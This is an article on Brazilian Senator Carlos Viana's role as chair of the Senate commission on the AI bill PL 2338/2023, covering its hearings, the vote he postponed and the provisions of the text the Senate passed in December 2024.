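# Senator Carlos Viana and Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023

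## Carlos Viana and the draft his commission inherited, up to August 2023

Carlos Viana is a Brazilian journalist and politician who has represented the state of Minas Gerais in the federal Senate since February 2019. From August 2023 to December 2024 he chaired the Senate's Temporary Internal Commission on Artificial Intelligence in Brazil (CTIA in Portuguese). The commission's main business was PL 2338/2023, the country's proposed general law on artificial intelligence (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill). Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed the bill, using a draft by a group of legal experts. In the commission, Senator Eduardo Gomes rewrote it as rapporteur, the member who reports on a bill and proposes the text for the vote. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025.

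Viana was born in 1963 in Braúnas, Minas Gerais. He earned a degree in journalism and spent six years promoting Germany in his home state for the airline Lufthansa. He then reported for several television stations, presented the news on TV Alterosa and Record Minas, and in 2004 went to New Jersey to edit a newspaper for Brazilians there. From 2007 he also presented *Plantão da Cidade*, a programme on Rádio Itatiaia, and he stayed on air until December 2018, two months after winning his Senate seat. Minas Gerais elected two senators that October, Viana and Pacheco.

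Viana has changed party often. He won his seat for the small Humanist Party of Solidarity, moved almost immediately to the Social Democratic Party (PSD), and joined the Brazilian Democratic Movement (MDB) in December 2021. In April 2022 he joined the Liberal Party (PL) of Jair Bolsonaro, then Brazil's president. Within days, Bolsonaro made him the government's leader in the Senate, a post that had been empty for almost four months, according to Congresso em Foco's *Bolsonaro escolhe como Carlos Viana novo líder do governo no Senado*. Viana ran for governor of Minas Gerais that year as Bolsonaro's candidate and lost. On 1 February 2023, hours before the Senate chose its president, he left the PL for Podemos, his present party.

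That last move brought results within weeks. Pacheco won a second term as the Senate's president and gave the chairs of all 14 standing committees to parties that had supported him, as reported in Correio Braziliense's *Oposição fica sem comissões no Senado* (2023). The PL got none, while Podemos got the committee on science, technology, innovation, communication and informatics (CCT), which elected Viana its chair by acclamation on 8 March 2023. Marcos Pontes, a PL senator and former astronaut who had been Bolsonaro's science minister, read out a protest that his bloc was the third largest in the Senate and by its own reckoning had a right to four chairs. The bloc abstained, though Pontes added that it had nothing personal against Viana.

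Viana came to the CCT as a generalist. Correio Braziliense (2025) describes the themes of his mandate as regional development and tourism, which he promotes as a way for Minas Gerais to depend less on mining. His first speech as chair, recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), was about unequal access to technology. He described a small-town public school that had received ten new computers from a government programme. Practically a single wire supplied the whole building, including the refrigerator, the freezer and the fans, and seven of the computers burned out when the staff switched them on. He also spoke about patents, university research and the 661 items awaiting a decision in the committee. Nobody at the meeting mentioned artificial intelligence. Senado Federal's *Relatório de Atividades 2023* (2023) records that in July the committee agreed to his proposal for a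 review of the obstacles to innovation in Brazil. He had chaired the committee for about five months when the AI commission began.

### How a bill passes through Congress

A bill needs the approval of both houses of Brazil's Congress, the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies, as the Black women's organisation Geledés (2023) explains in its guide to legislative work. A senator's bill starts in the Senate, whose president sends it to one or more committees. Each committee's chair gives the bill to a rapporteur, who recommends accepting or rejecting the amendments other senators propose. If the changes are extensive, the rapporteur offers a substitute text (*substitutivo*), a full rewrite that replaces the original if the members approve it. The Senate can join bills on the same subject and consider them together. Once one passes, the rest lapse.

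Some bills need only a committee's approval, but PL 2338 went through the commission and then the full Senate. Under article 65 of the Constitution, a bill passed by one chamber then goes to the other for review. If the Chamber of Deputies approves a Senate bill unchanged, it goes to the president to sign or veto. If the deputies reject it, it fails. If they amend it, it returns to the Senate, which can accept or refuse the amendments but cannot rewrite the text. The chamber where a bill begins therefore has the final say on its wording. This gave the Senate an advantage with PL 2338 that it would not have had with an older bill already before it, which had begun in the Chamber of Deputies.

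### The earlier bills and the jurists' draft

That older bill was PL 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, which the Chamber passed in 2021. The Senate had two bills of its own, PL 5051/2019 by Styvenson Valentim and PL 872/2021 by Veneziano Vital do Rêgo. Pedro Ramos, a lawyer and professor who compared the three in RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, found little to use in PL 5051, a short statement of principles from early in the debate. PL 872 was similar but had a section on the state's role and on digital education. He rated PL 21/2020 well above both for its definitions, which did not tie the law to any one technique, and for its fit with Brazil's data protection law. Even so, he thought it vague, with little on bias and discrimination and nothing on uses of AI too dangerous to allow. Other critics had accused it of serving the big technology companies.

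In 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a Commission of Jurists to work on the three bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur. The jurists began on 30 March 2022, held public hearings, took written contributions and approved their final report on 6 December, dates that Pacheco gives in Senado Federal's *Requerimento nº 722 de 2023* (2023). They had been asked to help draft a substitute for the existing bills, but in effect they wrote a new law. Pacheco filed a bill based on it under his own name, as PL 2338, on 3 May 2023. At a forum in Zurich in January 2024, he called the bill the fruit of a commission of jurists and said it had about 45 articles, Correio Braziliense (2024) reported.

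Ramos complained that the jurists' report never justified starting a new bill from zero. He offered rivalry between the two chambers as one possible explanation, along with the hostile mood towards big technology companies. Legislative procedure gives the rivalry explanation some weight. If the Senate had written the jurists' text into PL 21/2020, a Chamber bill, the deputies would have had the final say on every change. Starting a new bill in the Senate gave senators the final say instead, though no public statement by Pacheco shows that this was his motive.

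The draft takes a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. It bans uses of excessive risk, including disproportionate social scoring of citizens by public authorities. High-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, are lawful but carry extra duties. These include an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of the system's likely effects on people's rights and of the steps taken to limit them. Whatever the risk level, people affected by a system have the right to know that they are dealing with AI and, when its decision has serious consequences for them, to ask for an explanation, contest the result and request human review.

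Viana's commission summarised the remaining parts in its work plan, which appears in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 2ª Reunião* (2023). Suppliers and operators of AI would be liable for property and moral damage to individuals or groups. They would have to report serious incidents, and could draw up codes of good practice. The federal government would name an authority to apply the law. Under the draft, a person harmed by a high-risk system would not have to prove that the supplier or operator was at fault. For other systems, the law would presume fault, and the company would have to disprove it.

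This is where the jurists' draft differs most clearly from PL 21/2020. The Chamber's bill made fault the general basis of liability, so in most cases an injured person would have to prove negligence in a system whose workings they could not see. It also left oversight mainly to existing sector regulators. Because the bill mostly set out principles, a company could comply with most of it by doing what it already did. The jurists' draft set obligations and gave an authority the power to enforce them.

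Critics focused on the bill's resemblance to the European Union's AI Act, which also sorts uses of AI by risk and was still a proposal in August 2023. Ramos, writing in RedeGN that month or soon after, asked whether Brazil was about to "tropicalise" a European experiment once again. He worried that the EU's rules were part of its own contest with American technology companies, and that Brazil would be testing them before anyone knew their effects. He also argued that heavy, detailed duties could favour the largest companies, which can best afford to comply, and that a central regulator would be easier for industry to capture and might push aside prosecutors and courts. His last objection was that a list of high-risk uses written into a statute would become outdated.

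Ramos is a partner in a law firm and advises technology and communications companies, so he had clients with an interest in lighter rules. Still, he called the bill the most complete of the four and praised its treatment of excessive risk. Some of his objections also conflict. The draft let the regulator update the list of high-risk uses, which does much to answer the fear that the law would become obsolete, but gives more power to the central authority he distrusted. The commission disagreed with him about following Europe, arguing in its work plan that Brazil would risk isolation unless it kept its rules as consistent as possible with those abroad. That is a fair reply to the charge of copying, but it leaves open whether duties written for the European market suit a country with far fewer large AI companies. The point about compliance costs seems the strongest of his objections.

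### A commission with 120 days

In Request 722/2023, Pacheco asked for a temporary commission to examine PL 2338, instead of sending it to the CCT, the standing committee that Viana already chaired. The Senate agreed on 15 August 2023. The commission would have 13 full members, 13 alternates and up to 120 days to examine the jurists' bill together with the earlier ones and any new bills on the subject. The Senate later extended the deadline repeatedly, and the commission closed only on 17 December 2024, according to Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 722, de 2023* (2023). Three of the full members came from the PSD, the party of Pacheco, who did not sit on the commission himself. Podemos and the PL had two each, and six other parties had one each. Valentim and Vital do Rêgo, who had both written rival bills, had seats and would vote on the text meant to replace theirs.

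The commission first met on the afternoon of 16 August, for 18 minutes. Pontes opened the meeting and announced an agreement that Viana would be chair and he himself vice-chair, and the senators elected them by acclamation. The Senate's membership list, Senado Federal's *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, dates the election to 17 August, but the official result and the transcript both give the 16th. Gomes, of the PL, became rapporteur, also by prior agreement. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023) records him thanking Viana for his political groundwork with Pacheco, which suggests that Viana helped get the commission started. The PL, which had been shut out of every committee chair in March, now had both the vice-chair and the rapporteur.

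Uncontested elections for committee chair are normal in the Senate. Any committee member may stand, but party leaders usually agree on the posts among themselves and the members ratify the deal, as O Mundo Diplomático explains.

The chair decides when the commission meets and what is on its agenda, so he controls when it votes. Brasil de Fato reported that Viana decided to postpone the commission's vote in July 2024. The chair also presides over hearings, although the members approve the requests to hold them. He names the rapporteur too, which is normally his greatest influence over a bill's content, but in this case the agreement had settled that choice before Viana took his seat.

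On 23 August 2023, PL 2338 went to Gomes for his report. He would decide which amendments to recommend and write the substitute that the commission put to the vote. Viana could propose amendments like any other senator, but Gomes could advise against them. The Senate's *Regimento Interno* keeps the roles of chair and rapporteur separate by requiring a chair who acts as rapporteur to hand over the chair while the committee debates or votes on that matter. Pacheco, as author, had no special power over the wording once the commission had the bill, but as president of the Senate he controlled when the full chamber would take it up.

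## Viana's hearings, statements and postponements, August 2023 to November 2024

Viana began his chairmanship by explaining why AI needed a law. On 16 August 2023, he told the commission that many AI systems keep changing without anyone intervening, and that often their own makers do not know exactly how the algorithm works. He named opacity, unpredictability and uncontrollability as concerns, and also spoke of discrimination, giving the example of racial bias in social programmes that rely on wrong information. The transcript in Senado Federal's *1ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) shows that he denied wanting to limit the development of AI, but wanted limits that would protect human life and private data.

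Four weeks later, on 12 September, Viana spoke mostly about industry. He said the jurists had made an important legal contribution, but it could not take precedence over growth and the development of new fields. Developers, he said, must not feel so intimidated that they left Brazil to build their technology abroad. He had noticed that they worried about data protection and discrimination themselves, and wanted freedom to work within their companies' own ethics, according to Senado Federal's *2ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023).

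The two speeches are consistent if the law regulates how people use AI, not how they develop it. A company could then build any credit model it wanted and would owe duties only once a bank used it on customers. But a system is opaque or unpredictable because of how its developers built it, and a bank that buys it can do little to change that. A law that dealt with Viana's August concerns would have to put some duties on developers, the people he promised in September not to scare off. He did not say at either meeting which duties he would accept.

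### The work plan

In September the commission approved a work plan by Gomes with seven themes: an opening session on the commission's aims, the definition and history of AI, regulation abroad, gaps in Brazilian law, the effects of AI on the economy and jobs, copyright, and AI in public services. Gomes allowed about 90 days for hearings and written contributions and another 15 to write his report. If the commission's 120 days ran from its first meeting, they would have ended before it had a report to discuss.

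Pontes objected to one item, "innovation and the precautionary principle". Under that principle, a government may restrict something that could do serious harm before anyone has proved that it does. Pontes thought it enough to protect people's privacy and other interests directly. He argued that if Brazil also burdened innovation itself, it might restrict something that another country allowed and end up importing it. Viana asked whether Pontes wanted the principle removed, and Pontes replied that he wanted the item to cover only AI and innovation. Gomes agreed, accepted Pontes's other proposals, including a session on cybersecurity and sovereignty, and added an eighth theme of his own, on who should regulate AI.

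Pontes's argument is stronger for products that cross borders easily than for uses that Brazilian authorities choose themselves, such as an algorithm that decides who receives a benefit. Even after the change of wording, the bill kept precautionary measures, including the jurists' bans and impact assessments.

### The hearings

Pontes, not Viana, chaired most of the hearings, as both Pontes and Gomes told the commission in 2024. Gomes linked this to Viana's plans to run for mayor of Belo Horizonte, the capital of Minas Gerais.

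Counts of the hearings vary. On 18 June 2024 Viana said there had been nine, while Fabiano Contarato, a senator from the governing Workers' Party (PT), said ten, with more than 80 guests. The same afternoon, Gomes spoke of more than 300 hearings and seminars, which must include many events outside the commission. Gomes's report of 4 July gives a total of 12 hearings, including three held on 1–3 July, which agrees with Viana's count of nine. On 9 July Gomes counted 87 presentations to the commission, plus 16 in a debate before the full Senate.

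At the opening meeting, Viana greeted Google's representative and announced that Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at the company, would come the following week for a joint session with the science committee. Viana said they would discuss the legislation that critics had labelled a "censorship law", and that he wanted social networks to bear more responsibility. Ten months later, he was trying to keep that subject out of the AI debate.

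Viana presided over the full Senate's debate on 11 June 2024. He read out the names of 14 invited speakers, who are listed in Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024). They included officials from the finance ministry and the presidency, a federal prosecutor and the law professor Ana Frazão. Marcelo Almeida represented the software companies' association, Rafael Zanatta the research group Data Privacy Brasil, and Dalton Morato an association that defends reproduction rights. Miguel Matos, who chaired Congress's advisory council on communications, backed the bill. He argued that sorting systems by risk lets regulators concentrate on those that need watching without stifling the rest.

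Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, of the National Council of Justice, said nobody in the legal system wanted a robot for a judge. Most of the AI then running in Brazilian courts sorted cases, matching each to a precedent or rule that might apply. The Supreme Court was testing generative AI to summarise case files, and a court in Paraná had a system that answered questions about case law, but both were still expensive to run. His examples support the idea of regulating AI according to how it is used, because the same technology can sort cases or decide them.

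The senators who argued against the bill in the commission were mainly those who had met with companies. Izalci Lucas, of the PL, brought a report by the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and said the bill would hold back start-ups, whose young founders could do the same work over the internet for other countries. He also complained that its first article regulated the technology rather than its uses. On the other side, Rogério Carvalho, of the PT, argued that AI would soon guide much of what society does, so the law had to require integrity from those who build and use it. He also wanted a strong regulator, because no legislature could foresee everything AI would do.

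### Viana on risk and sovereignty

In April 2024 Viana still wanted a law that was clear about privacy and discrimination and also gave developers freedom, he said in Senado Federal's *15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). He now added that any such law would quickly become outdated, and compared it to environmental law, which he said always arrives late because industry has already moved on to new chemicals.

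Viana's speech at the June debate focused much more on harm. He said that people's fascination with AI had hidden its risks. He argued that companies had trained their systems on other people's work, often without keeping track of the sources, and that authors deserved recognition and perhaps payment. He considered deepfakes more dangerous than ordinary fake news. He also warned that a person might have trouble getting a loan because an AI had found that relatives were behind on their debts, or buying health insurance because of a parent's illness. Viana said the focus should be the well-being of the people affected, not mere gains in productivity, though he also called the outright rejection of technology almost childish.

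His own amendments to the bill are in some tension with that speech. Amendment 3 proposed removing systems that assess people's capacity for debt from the high-risk class, which would have freed them from the extra duties. His example of the refused loan involved such systems. Gomes at first rejected that part of the amendment because, he said, these systems undeniably have serious consequences for people. In his revised July report, he removed them from the high-risk list and cited Viana's amendment as the reason (Senado Federal, *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024).

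Gomes rejected two further amendments by Viana. One dealt with the right to take a complaint to the authorities or the courts. Gomes grouped it with a proposal by Pontes and replied that the Constitution guaranteed this right, so the law should not limit or remove it. The other would have changed the duties of companies that develop general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks. Viana's speeches had moved towards protection by June 2024, but he favoured the lighter rule on credit, where the bill required a choice.

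Viana said little about catastrophic risk. In the June speech he called it a great danger to hand certain decisions over to AI entirely. He said that in an extreme situation this could make real the science fiction stories in which intelligent machines destroy human lives. He did not say how likely he thought this was, and he proposed nothing specific to prevent it. Pontes dismissed such fears. He told the commission on 4 July that a Terminator who walks in shooting "does not exist" and that senators should not legislate out of fear.

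Viana spoke of sovereignty more often. At the same July meeting, he said that other countries had their own rules, but Brazil had the right and the duty to write its own version. On 9 July he used the word again when discussing lobbying, saying that the various industries would try to control the bill if senators let them. In both cases he meant Congress's freedom to decide, rather than ownership of the data centres or models that Brazilians use, which is the usual meaning of "digital sovereignty". He also said on 9 July that Brazil had to move together with the most developed nations, so he was not proposing to ignore foreign law.

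### From a preliminary text to three more hearings

Gomes presented a preliminary text, not yet a formal report, on 24 April 2024, eight months after the commission began. He said he was publishing it early for transparency and invited criticism. Suggestions were due by 8 May, according to the minutes in Senado Federal (2024). Alexandre Padilha, the minister who handled President Lula's relations with Congress, attended the meeting and asked for the bill to advance as quickly as possible. He hoped Congress would finish it that year, while Brazil held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

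By mid-June the commission had extended its mandate twice and spent about three weeks trying to get the formal report read. Viana lost patience on 18 June, saying that the commission would expire in August and that Congress was about to begin its July recess. He promised a vote before then and warned that requests made only to "delay, delay, delay" would be a disservice to the country, according to Senado Federal's *16ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). He was suspicious of groups that had taken part in the hearings, submitted 40 amendments and now wanted to submit 40 or 50 more.

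Pontes still asked for five more hearings. He pointed out that the earlier ones had discussed Pacheco's original bill, which Gomes had since changed substantially. He also said Brazil was not in a race with other countries. He recalled driving on a bad stretch of the BR-101 highway at night in fog, when he would wait for a bus to overtake him and then follow 50 or 100 metres behind because its driver knew the road. Laércio Oliveira, of the centre-right Progressistas, agreed. He had submitted almost 30 amendments, and he called the AI bill a baby compared with one he was about to report on, which had been in Congress for 12 years.

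Contarato objected that the commission had debated the subject exhaustively, and that the full Senate and the Chamber could still change the text. Jaques Wagner, the government's leader in the Senate, also wanted a vote before the recess. But the members approved Pontes's request, and Viana let the report be read the same day. Gomes read it with some embarrassment. Last-minute negotiations had left him with a text he said he did not entirely agree with.

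Pontes had the better argument about the hearings, because people cannot comment on a text they have not seen. His case for waiting was less convincing, because Brazil could learn little from its own mistakes while it had no law.

The commission held the extra hearings over three days at the start of July. By 4 July, when Gomes read a revised report, senators had filed 129 amendments and he had received almost 2,500 pages of contributions. Viana set the vote for 10 a.m. on Tuesday 9 July. He said Pacheco had asked for a vote on the text in the week of 15 July.

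### The vote that Viana called off

The meeting of 9 July began with a dispute over procedure. Before a vote, members may ask for *vista*, a pause of up to five days to study the report. Marcos Rogério, a PL senator, argued that Viana had granted one on 4 July and that it was void because only six members were registered as present, too few for a decision. Viana replied that he had granted the pause at the 18th meeting and had only made a comment on 4 July.

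The transcripts do not support Viana's account. He granted a pause on 18 June, at the 16th meeting, and on 4 July he again declared one granted. Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) shows that the 18th meeting was a public hearing on 2 July, so he had probably confused the 16th meeting's date with its number. The discrepancy made no difference because he had already decided not to hold the vote.

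Senado Federal's *21ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records Viana telling the senators that there would be no vote until the commission had cleared up the disputed points one by one. "It is my decision, as chair of this commission," he said. He blamed people who made money on social media by telling the public that the bill meant censorship, and said the Senate was no place for that kind of circus. He argued that a bill this controversial would not pass the full Senate or the Chamber anyway, and that if 1% or 2% of the text was in doubt, senators should take it out and save the rest. He also said he had maintained from the start that there was no hurry, which is hard to reconcile with his promise three weeks earlier.

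Viana was right that opponents were bringing the fight over social media into a bill about AI, but he overstated how separate the two were. In June he said that the report stayed well away from fake news, but in April Gomes had told the commission that his chapter on generative AI included duties meant to prevent fake news and hate. The July text still classified as high-risk some systems that recommend or distribute online content on a large scale, though Gomes had narrowed the category. Marcos Rogério was partly right to complain that much of the bill was about the internet in general.

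The PL senators welcomed the delay. Izalci Lucas congratulated Viana and asked him to wait until after the recess, while Marcos Rogério praised the gesture and said he wanted to go through the text with colleagues in private first. Pontes supported more discussion but warned against an "infinite loop". Rogério Carvalho came closest to objecting. He accepted that the text needed adjusting but wanted the commission to settle the matter before Brazil fell behind again.

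Gomes, whose report Viana had just shelved, backed him. He said that if the commission approved the text that day, it would sit idle over the recess and might then go to a Chamber of Deputies that had not agreed to take it up. He mentioned a video streaming bill that the Senate had passed unanimously and the deputies had not acted on. He was angrier with the CNI, though he did not name it. He said an institution had brought ten points to the negotiations, won nine, and then published a note attacking the commission's whole work over the tenth.

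Brasil de Fato attributed the failure to vote to lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and to resistance from the right. Both are visible in the transcript, but they do not fully explain the delay. Gomes, himself a member of the right-wing opposition, also had a practical reason to wait, because a quick win in committee would have achieved little without a deal in the Chamber.

Viana named no new date at the meeting. He wanted the commission to vote after the municipal elections in October, according to Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024). He was planning to stand in those elections himself. At the commission's first meeting, Gomes had joked about Viana's good polls in Belo Horizonte. He called Viana a candidate for mayor in April and, on 9 July, a *pré-candidato*, the Brazilian term for someone who intends to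 run but has not yet registered. Neither Viana nor anyone else at the July meeting gave his campaign as a reason for the delay. Pontes defended the wait in an interview with Congresso em Foco, saying that large companies already had their own compliance rules, so the public was not at risk, and that it was "silly" to rush.

Viana also asked the Senate to extend the commission by 156 days, which would have carried it well past October. His request was registered on 9 July, the day he called off the vote, but it lapsed because the Senate approved another for the same purpose on 17 July, according to Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 513, de 2024* (2024). The commission still had not voted when the elections ended. Viana had promised to hold the vote before the recess. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes presented his next version on 28 November, more than four months later.

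## The text the Senate passed in December 2024

Gomes read out his new version of the bill on 28 November 2024, 470 days after the commission's first meeting. In the Senado Federal transcript, he warns that legislating too early can stifle innovation and legislating too late can allow irreparable harm. He had relaxed several duties but kept what he called a resistant core of rights and protections. His main concession was to make the preliminary assessment, in which a company works out how risky its own system is, voluntary rather than compulsory for most systems.

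Viana gave senators until Monday 2 December to propose further amendments and set the vote for the next day. He ruled out any more pauses to study the report. Viana thanked Gomes for accepting his amendment on incentives for data centres, a subject that Chinese officials had raised when he and Rogério Carvalho visited in October. He argued that Brazil was still far from competing with the creators of AI but could house their machines, because it had clean energy and no earthquakes. On 2 December he proposed another amendment to create free-trade zones for AI data centres, which Gomes rejected because duty-free imports could hurt Brazilian equipment makers.

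By 3 December senators had filed 49 more amendments, and the commission postponed that day's meeting by 48 hours. Brasil de Fato reported that the industry confederation CNI, Google and Meta were still resisting the bill. Gomes filed another revision the same day. In Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the 5 December list of accepted amendments has one more entry than the 3 December list. The delay gave the opposition at least this one further concession, an amendment on freedom of expression by Marcos Rogério of the opposition PL.

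Government and opposition senators had reached an agreement before the commission met on 5 December. The government's senators would vote for a text without several passages they wanted, and the opposition would accept copyright rules that Marcos Rogério thought belonged in another law. Both sides kept the right to reopen these points in the full Senate. Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024) records Gomes thanking the bankers' federation, artists, digital rights groups and even the CNI, which had attacked his text in July. *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Covington, puts the number of amendments in the final report at 85.

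Viana said he had spoken to the senators one by one to get the bill this far. Marcos Rogério praised him for pressing to schedule it while staying flexible about members' concerns. Just before the vote, Viana declared on behalf of all the senators who had taken part that only people who manipulate fake news fail to defend the integrity of information. However, Marcos Rogério had just attacked the concept of information integrity as an invitation to government control, and Gomes had cut several provisions on it. Viana then held a symbolic vote, without a count of individual votes, and declared the report approved.

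The commission also approved two requests for urgency, and the full Senate accepted them that day but postponed the bill. Senators proposed 45 more amendments in the full Senate. Their sponsors withdrew 14, and Gomes, now rapporteur for the full Senate, recommended rejecting the other 31. The PL, the PT and the Progressistas had each requested a separate vote on one amendment, but none of these requests was still pending when the Senate passed the bill on 10 December, again by symbolic vote. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* named three senators who opposed the bill, Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Eduardo Girão. The official record also lists Magno Malta. The seven other bills under consideration, including the Chamber's PL 21/2020, lapsed.

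### What the bill covers and what it bans

The approved text (Senado Federal, 2024) applies to those who develop, distribute or deploy AI systems. Article 1 exempts personal use with no economic purpose, systems made and used solely for national defence, and services that only store or carry data. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real conditions. Regulators must write lighter rules for some open systems and for projects in the public interest.

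Article 13 bans uses of excessive risk, including developing or using AI to induce people to behave in ways that harm their health, safety or other basic rights, to exploit their vulnerabilities for that purpose, or to help create sexual abuse material involving children. It keeps the original ban on disproportionate social scoring by public authorities. It also bans autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. But because Article 1 exempts national defence, that ban would probably not apply to the weapons of Brazil's own armed forces.

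The ban on identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, for example with facial recognition cameras, has four exceptions:

- a criminal investigation or prosecution, if a judge has authorised it in advance, there is reasonable evidence against the suspect, no other means will do and the offence is not a minor one;
- a search for crime victims or missing people, or a serious and imminent threat to life;
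- a crime in progress that carries more than two years in prison, if the police inform a judge immediately;
- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other court-ordered restrictions.

Pacheco's original bill was stricter on this point. It required both a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation, according to the English version in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023). The Senate's text requires no further law, and it requires a judge's prior approval only for the first exception.

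The bill is less clear about crime prediction. Article 13 bans systems that use someone's traits or past behaviour to assess the risk that they will offend. Yet some systems that predict offences by profiling people count as high-risk under Article 14, and are therefore lawful. Regulators or courts would have to draw the line between the two categories.

### High-risk systems and the people they affect

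Article 14 lists 12 groups of high-risk uses, including admission to schools and universities, recruitment, access to essential services, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, border control and helping judges apply the law. Some entries apply only where there is a significant risk of harm. The article also excludes systems that do not influence the decision or that perform only a narrow procedural task.

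Regulators can add uses to the list under Article 15 if at least one of ten criteria applies, such as irreversible damage or a serious effect on vulnerable people. Article 16 requires them to consult the public and study the likely impact of the change first. Gomes defended the open list on 5 December, arguing that a closed one would soon be out of date and would give an unfair advantage to sectors whose risky uses Congress had failed to name. He accepted some limits on the regulators' discretion.

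The original bill required a preliminary assessment of every system, and the provider had to keep a record even if it concluded that the risk was low. Article 12 of the Senate text makes the assessment optional, though companies that do one may get faster treatment in later checks. A company that skips it must still meet the other duties for high-risk systems, and the regulator can still reclassify a system after hearing the company. But regulators will often have no record of why a company thought its system was harmless, which weakens enforcement even if the change saves many firms some paperwork.

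Article 25 requires the developer of a high-risk system or the organisation that introduces it, depending on their roles, to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before the system goes into use. The assessment must weigh benefits as well as risks. The company must update it throughout the system's life and publish the conclusions, excluding trade secrets. Article 18 also requires testing, documentation and measures against discriminatory bias.

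Anyone affected by an AI system keeps the rights to know that they are dealing with one, to privacy, and to protection from unlawful discrimination. But Article 6 gives the rights to an explanation, to challenge a decision, and to human review only to people affected by high-risk systems, a limit that the original bill did not have. The Senate's text also lets the regulator set the deadline for companies to explain a decision, which the original bill set at 15 days with one possible extension.

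### General-purpose models

Articles 29 to 33 deal with general-purpose AI and with generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code. Developers of these systems must still carry out a preliminary assessment (DataGuidance, 2024), which has to cover systemic risk. The bill defines systemic risk as possible harmful effects with a significant impact on individual and social rights. The definition includes no threshold of computing power or ability.

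Article 30 sets conditions for the commercial release of models that pose systemic risk. The developer must describe the model, document its tests and record any risks it could not remove. The developer must also use lawfully collected data, publish a summary of the training data and try to reduce energy use. Open-source models are not exempt, though regulators may simplify or waive these duties. Developers who offer a model for others to build on must help them manage the risks.

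These articles come closest to addressing Viana's worry in August 2023 that developers often did not understand their own systems. They would produce more information about such models, but Article 30 does not forbid the release of a model with serious remaining risks and only requires the developer to document those risks.

### Incidents, liability and regulators

Under Article 42, companies must report serious incidents to the regulator for their sector. Such incidents include danger to life, interruption of critical infrastructure and serious violations of basic rights or the democratic process. The duty begins only after that regulator sets a deadline and defines how serious an incident must be.

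The Senate dropped the liability rule in the jurists' draft, under which victims of high-risk systems did not have to prove fault. Articles 35 and 36 instead refer consumer cases to the Consumer Defence Code and others mainly to the Civil Code. Judges must consider the system's autonomy and level of risk when they decide which rules apply. Article 37 requires the judge to shift the burden of proof to the other side if the victim is at a disadvantage or the way the system works makes proof too burdensome. This is less predictable than the jurists' rule, because a victim may not know who has to prove what until the case is in court.

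Article 45 authorises the government to create the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA). The data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate it and issue general rules. Existing regulators would write and enforce detailed rules for their own sectors, and the ANPD would supervise any business without a regulator of its own. Gomes preferred this to a single new agency, which he thought would add bureaucracy. He conceded that the ANPD would need investment and restructuring to do the job. The maximum fine is R$50 million (about US$8 million) or 2% of annual revenue, according to FairNow's compliance guide, *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?*.

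### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a program that ranks job applications, and its recruiters read only the top 50. Article 14 lists the screening and evaluation of candidates, so the program is high-risk. The chain could not call it just a procedural aid, because the ranking determines which applications the recruiters read. A program that only converted CVs into the same format would probably not be high-risk.

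The chain may skip the preliminary assessment, but it and the developer must complete an impact assessment before the program goes into use, with the work divided according to their roles. If the program marked down gaps in employment, for example, that seemingly neutral rule could disadvantage women who had taken time off to raise children. The chain would have to test for such effects, act on them and document how far people supervised the results. The developer would have to supply enough information for the chain to interpret the rankings. Applicants must know that they are dealing with AI.

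Under the Senate text, an applicant rejected by a supermarket chain's ranking program could ask for a free explanation in plain language, challenge the ranking and request a human review. She could not demand the program's trade secrets. If the chain refused, she could go to court, alone or with others, or complain to the regulator. That would probably be the ANPD, because supermarkets have no obvious sector regulator.

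If the chain had revenue of R$200 million a year, a fine of 2% would be R$4 million. A 2% fine would reach R$50 million only if revenue were R$2.5 billion. If the chain had followed a recognised code of good practice, the regulator could take that into account when setting the penalty. The applicant would sue for compensation separately, under ordinary civil law and any special law that applied, but a judge could make the chain prove its case if the applicant had no realistic way to examine the program.

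### Copyrighted works used in training

The final negotiations left the copyright chapter largely unchanged. A company that trains AI on protected works must disclose which works it used and pay their owners, who can also forbid the use. Research institutions, libraries, archives and museums have an exception for non-commercial work. In December Gomes accepted one amendment on copyright in full and seven in part, and rejected four. He said the result struck a better balance between the affected sectors and avoided undue restrictions on authors' rights.

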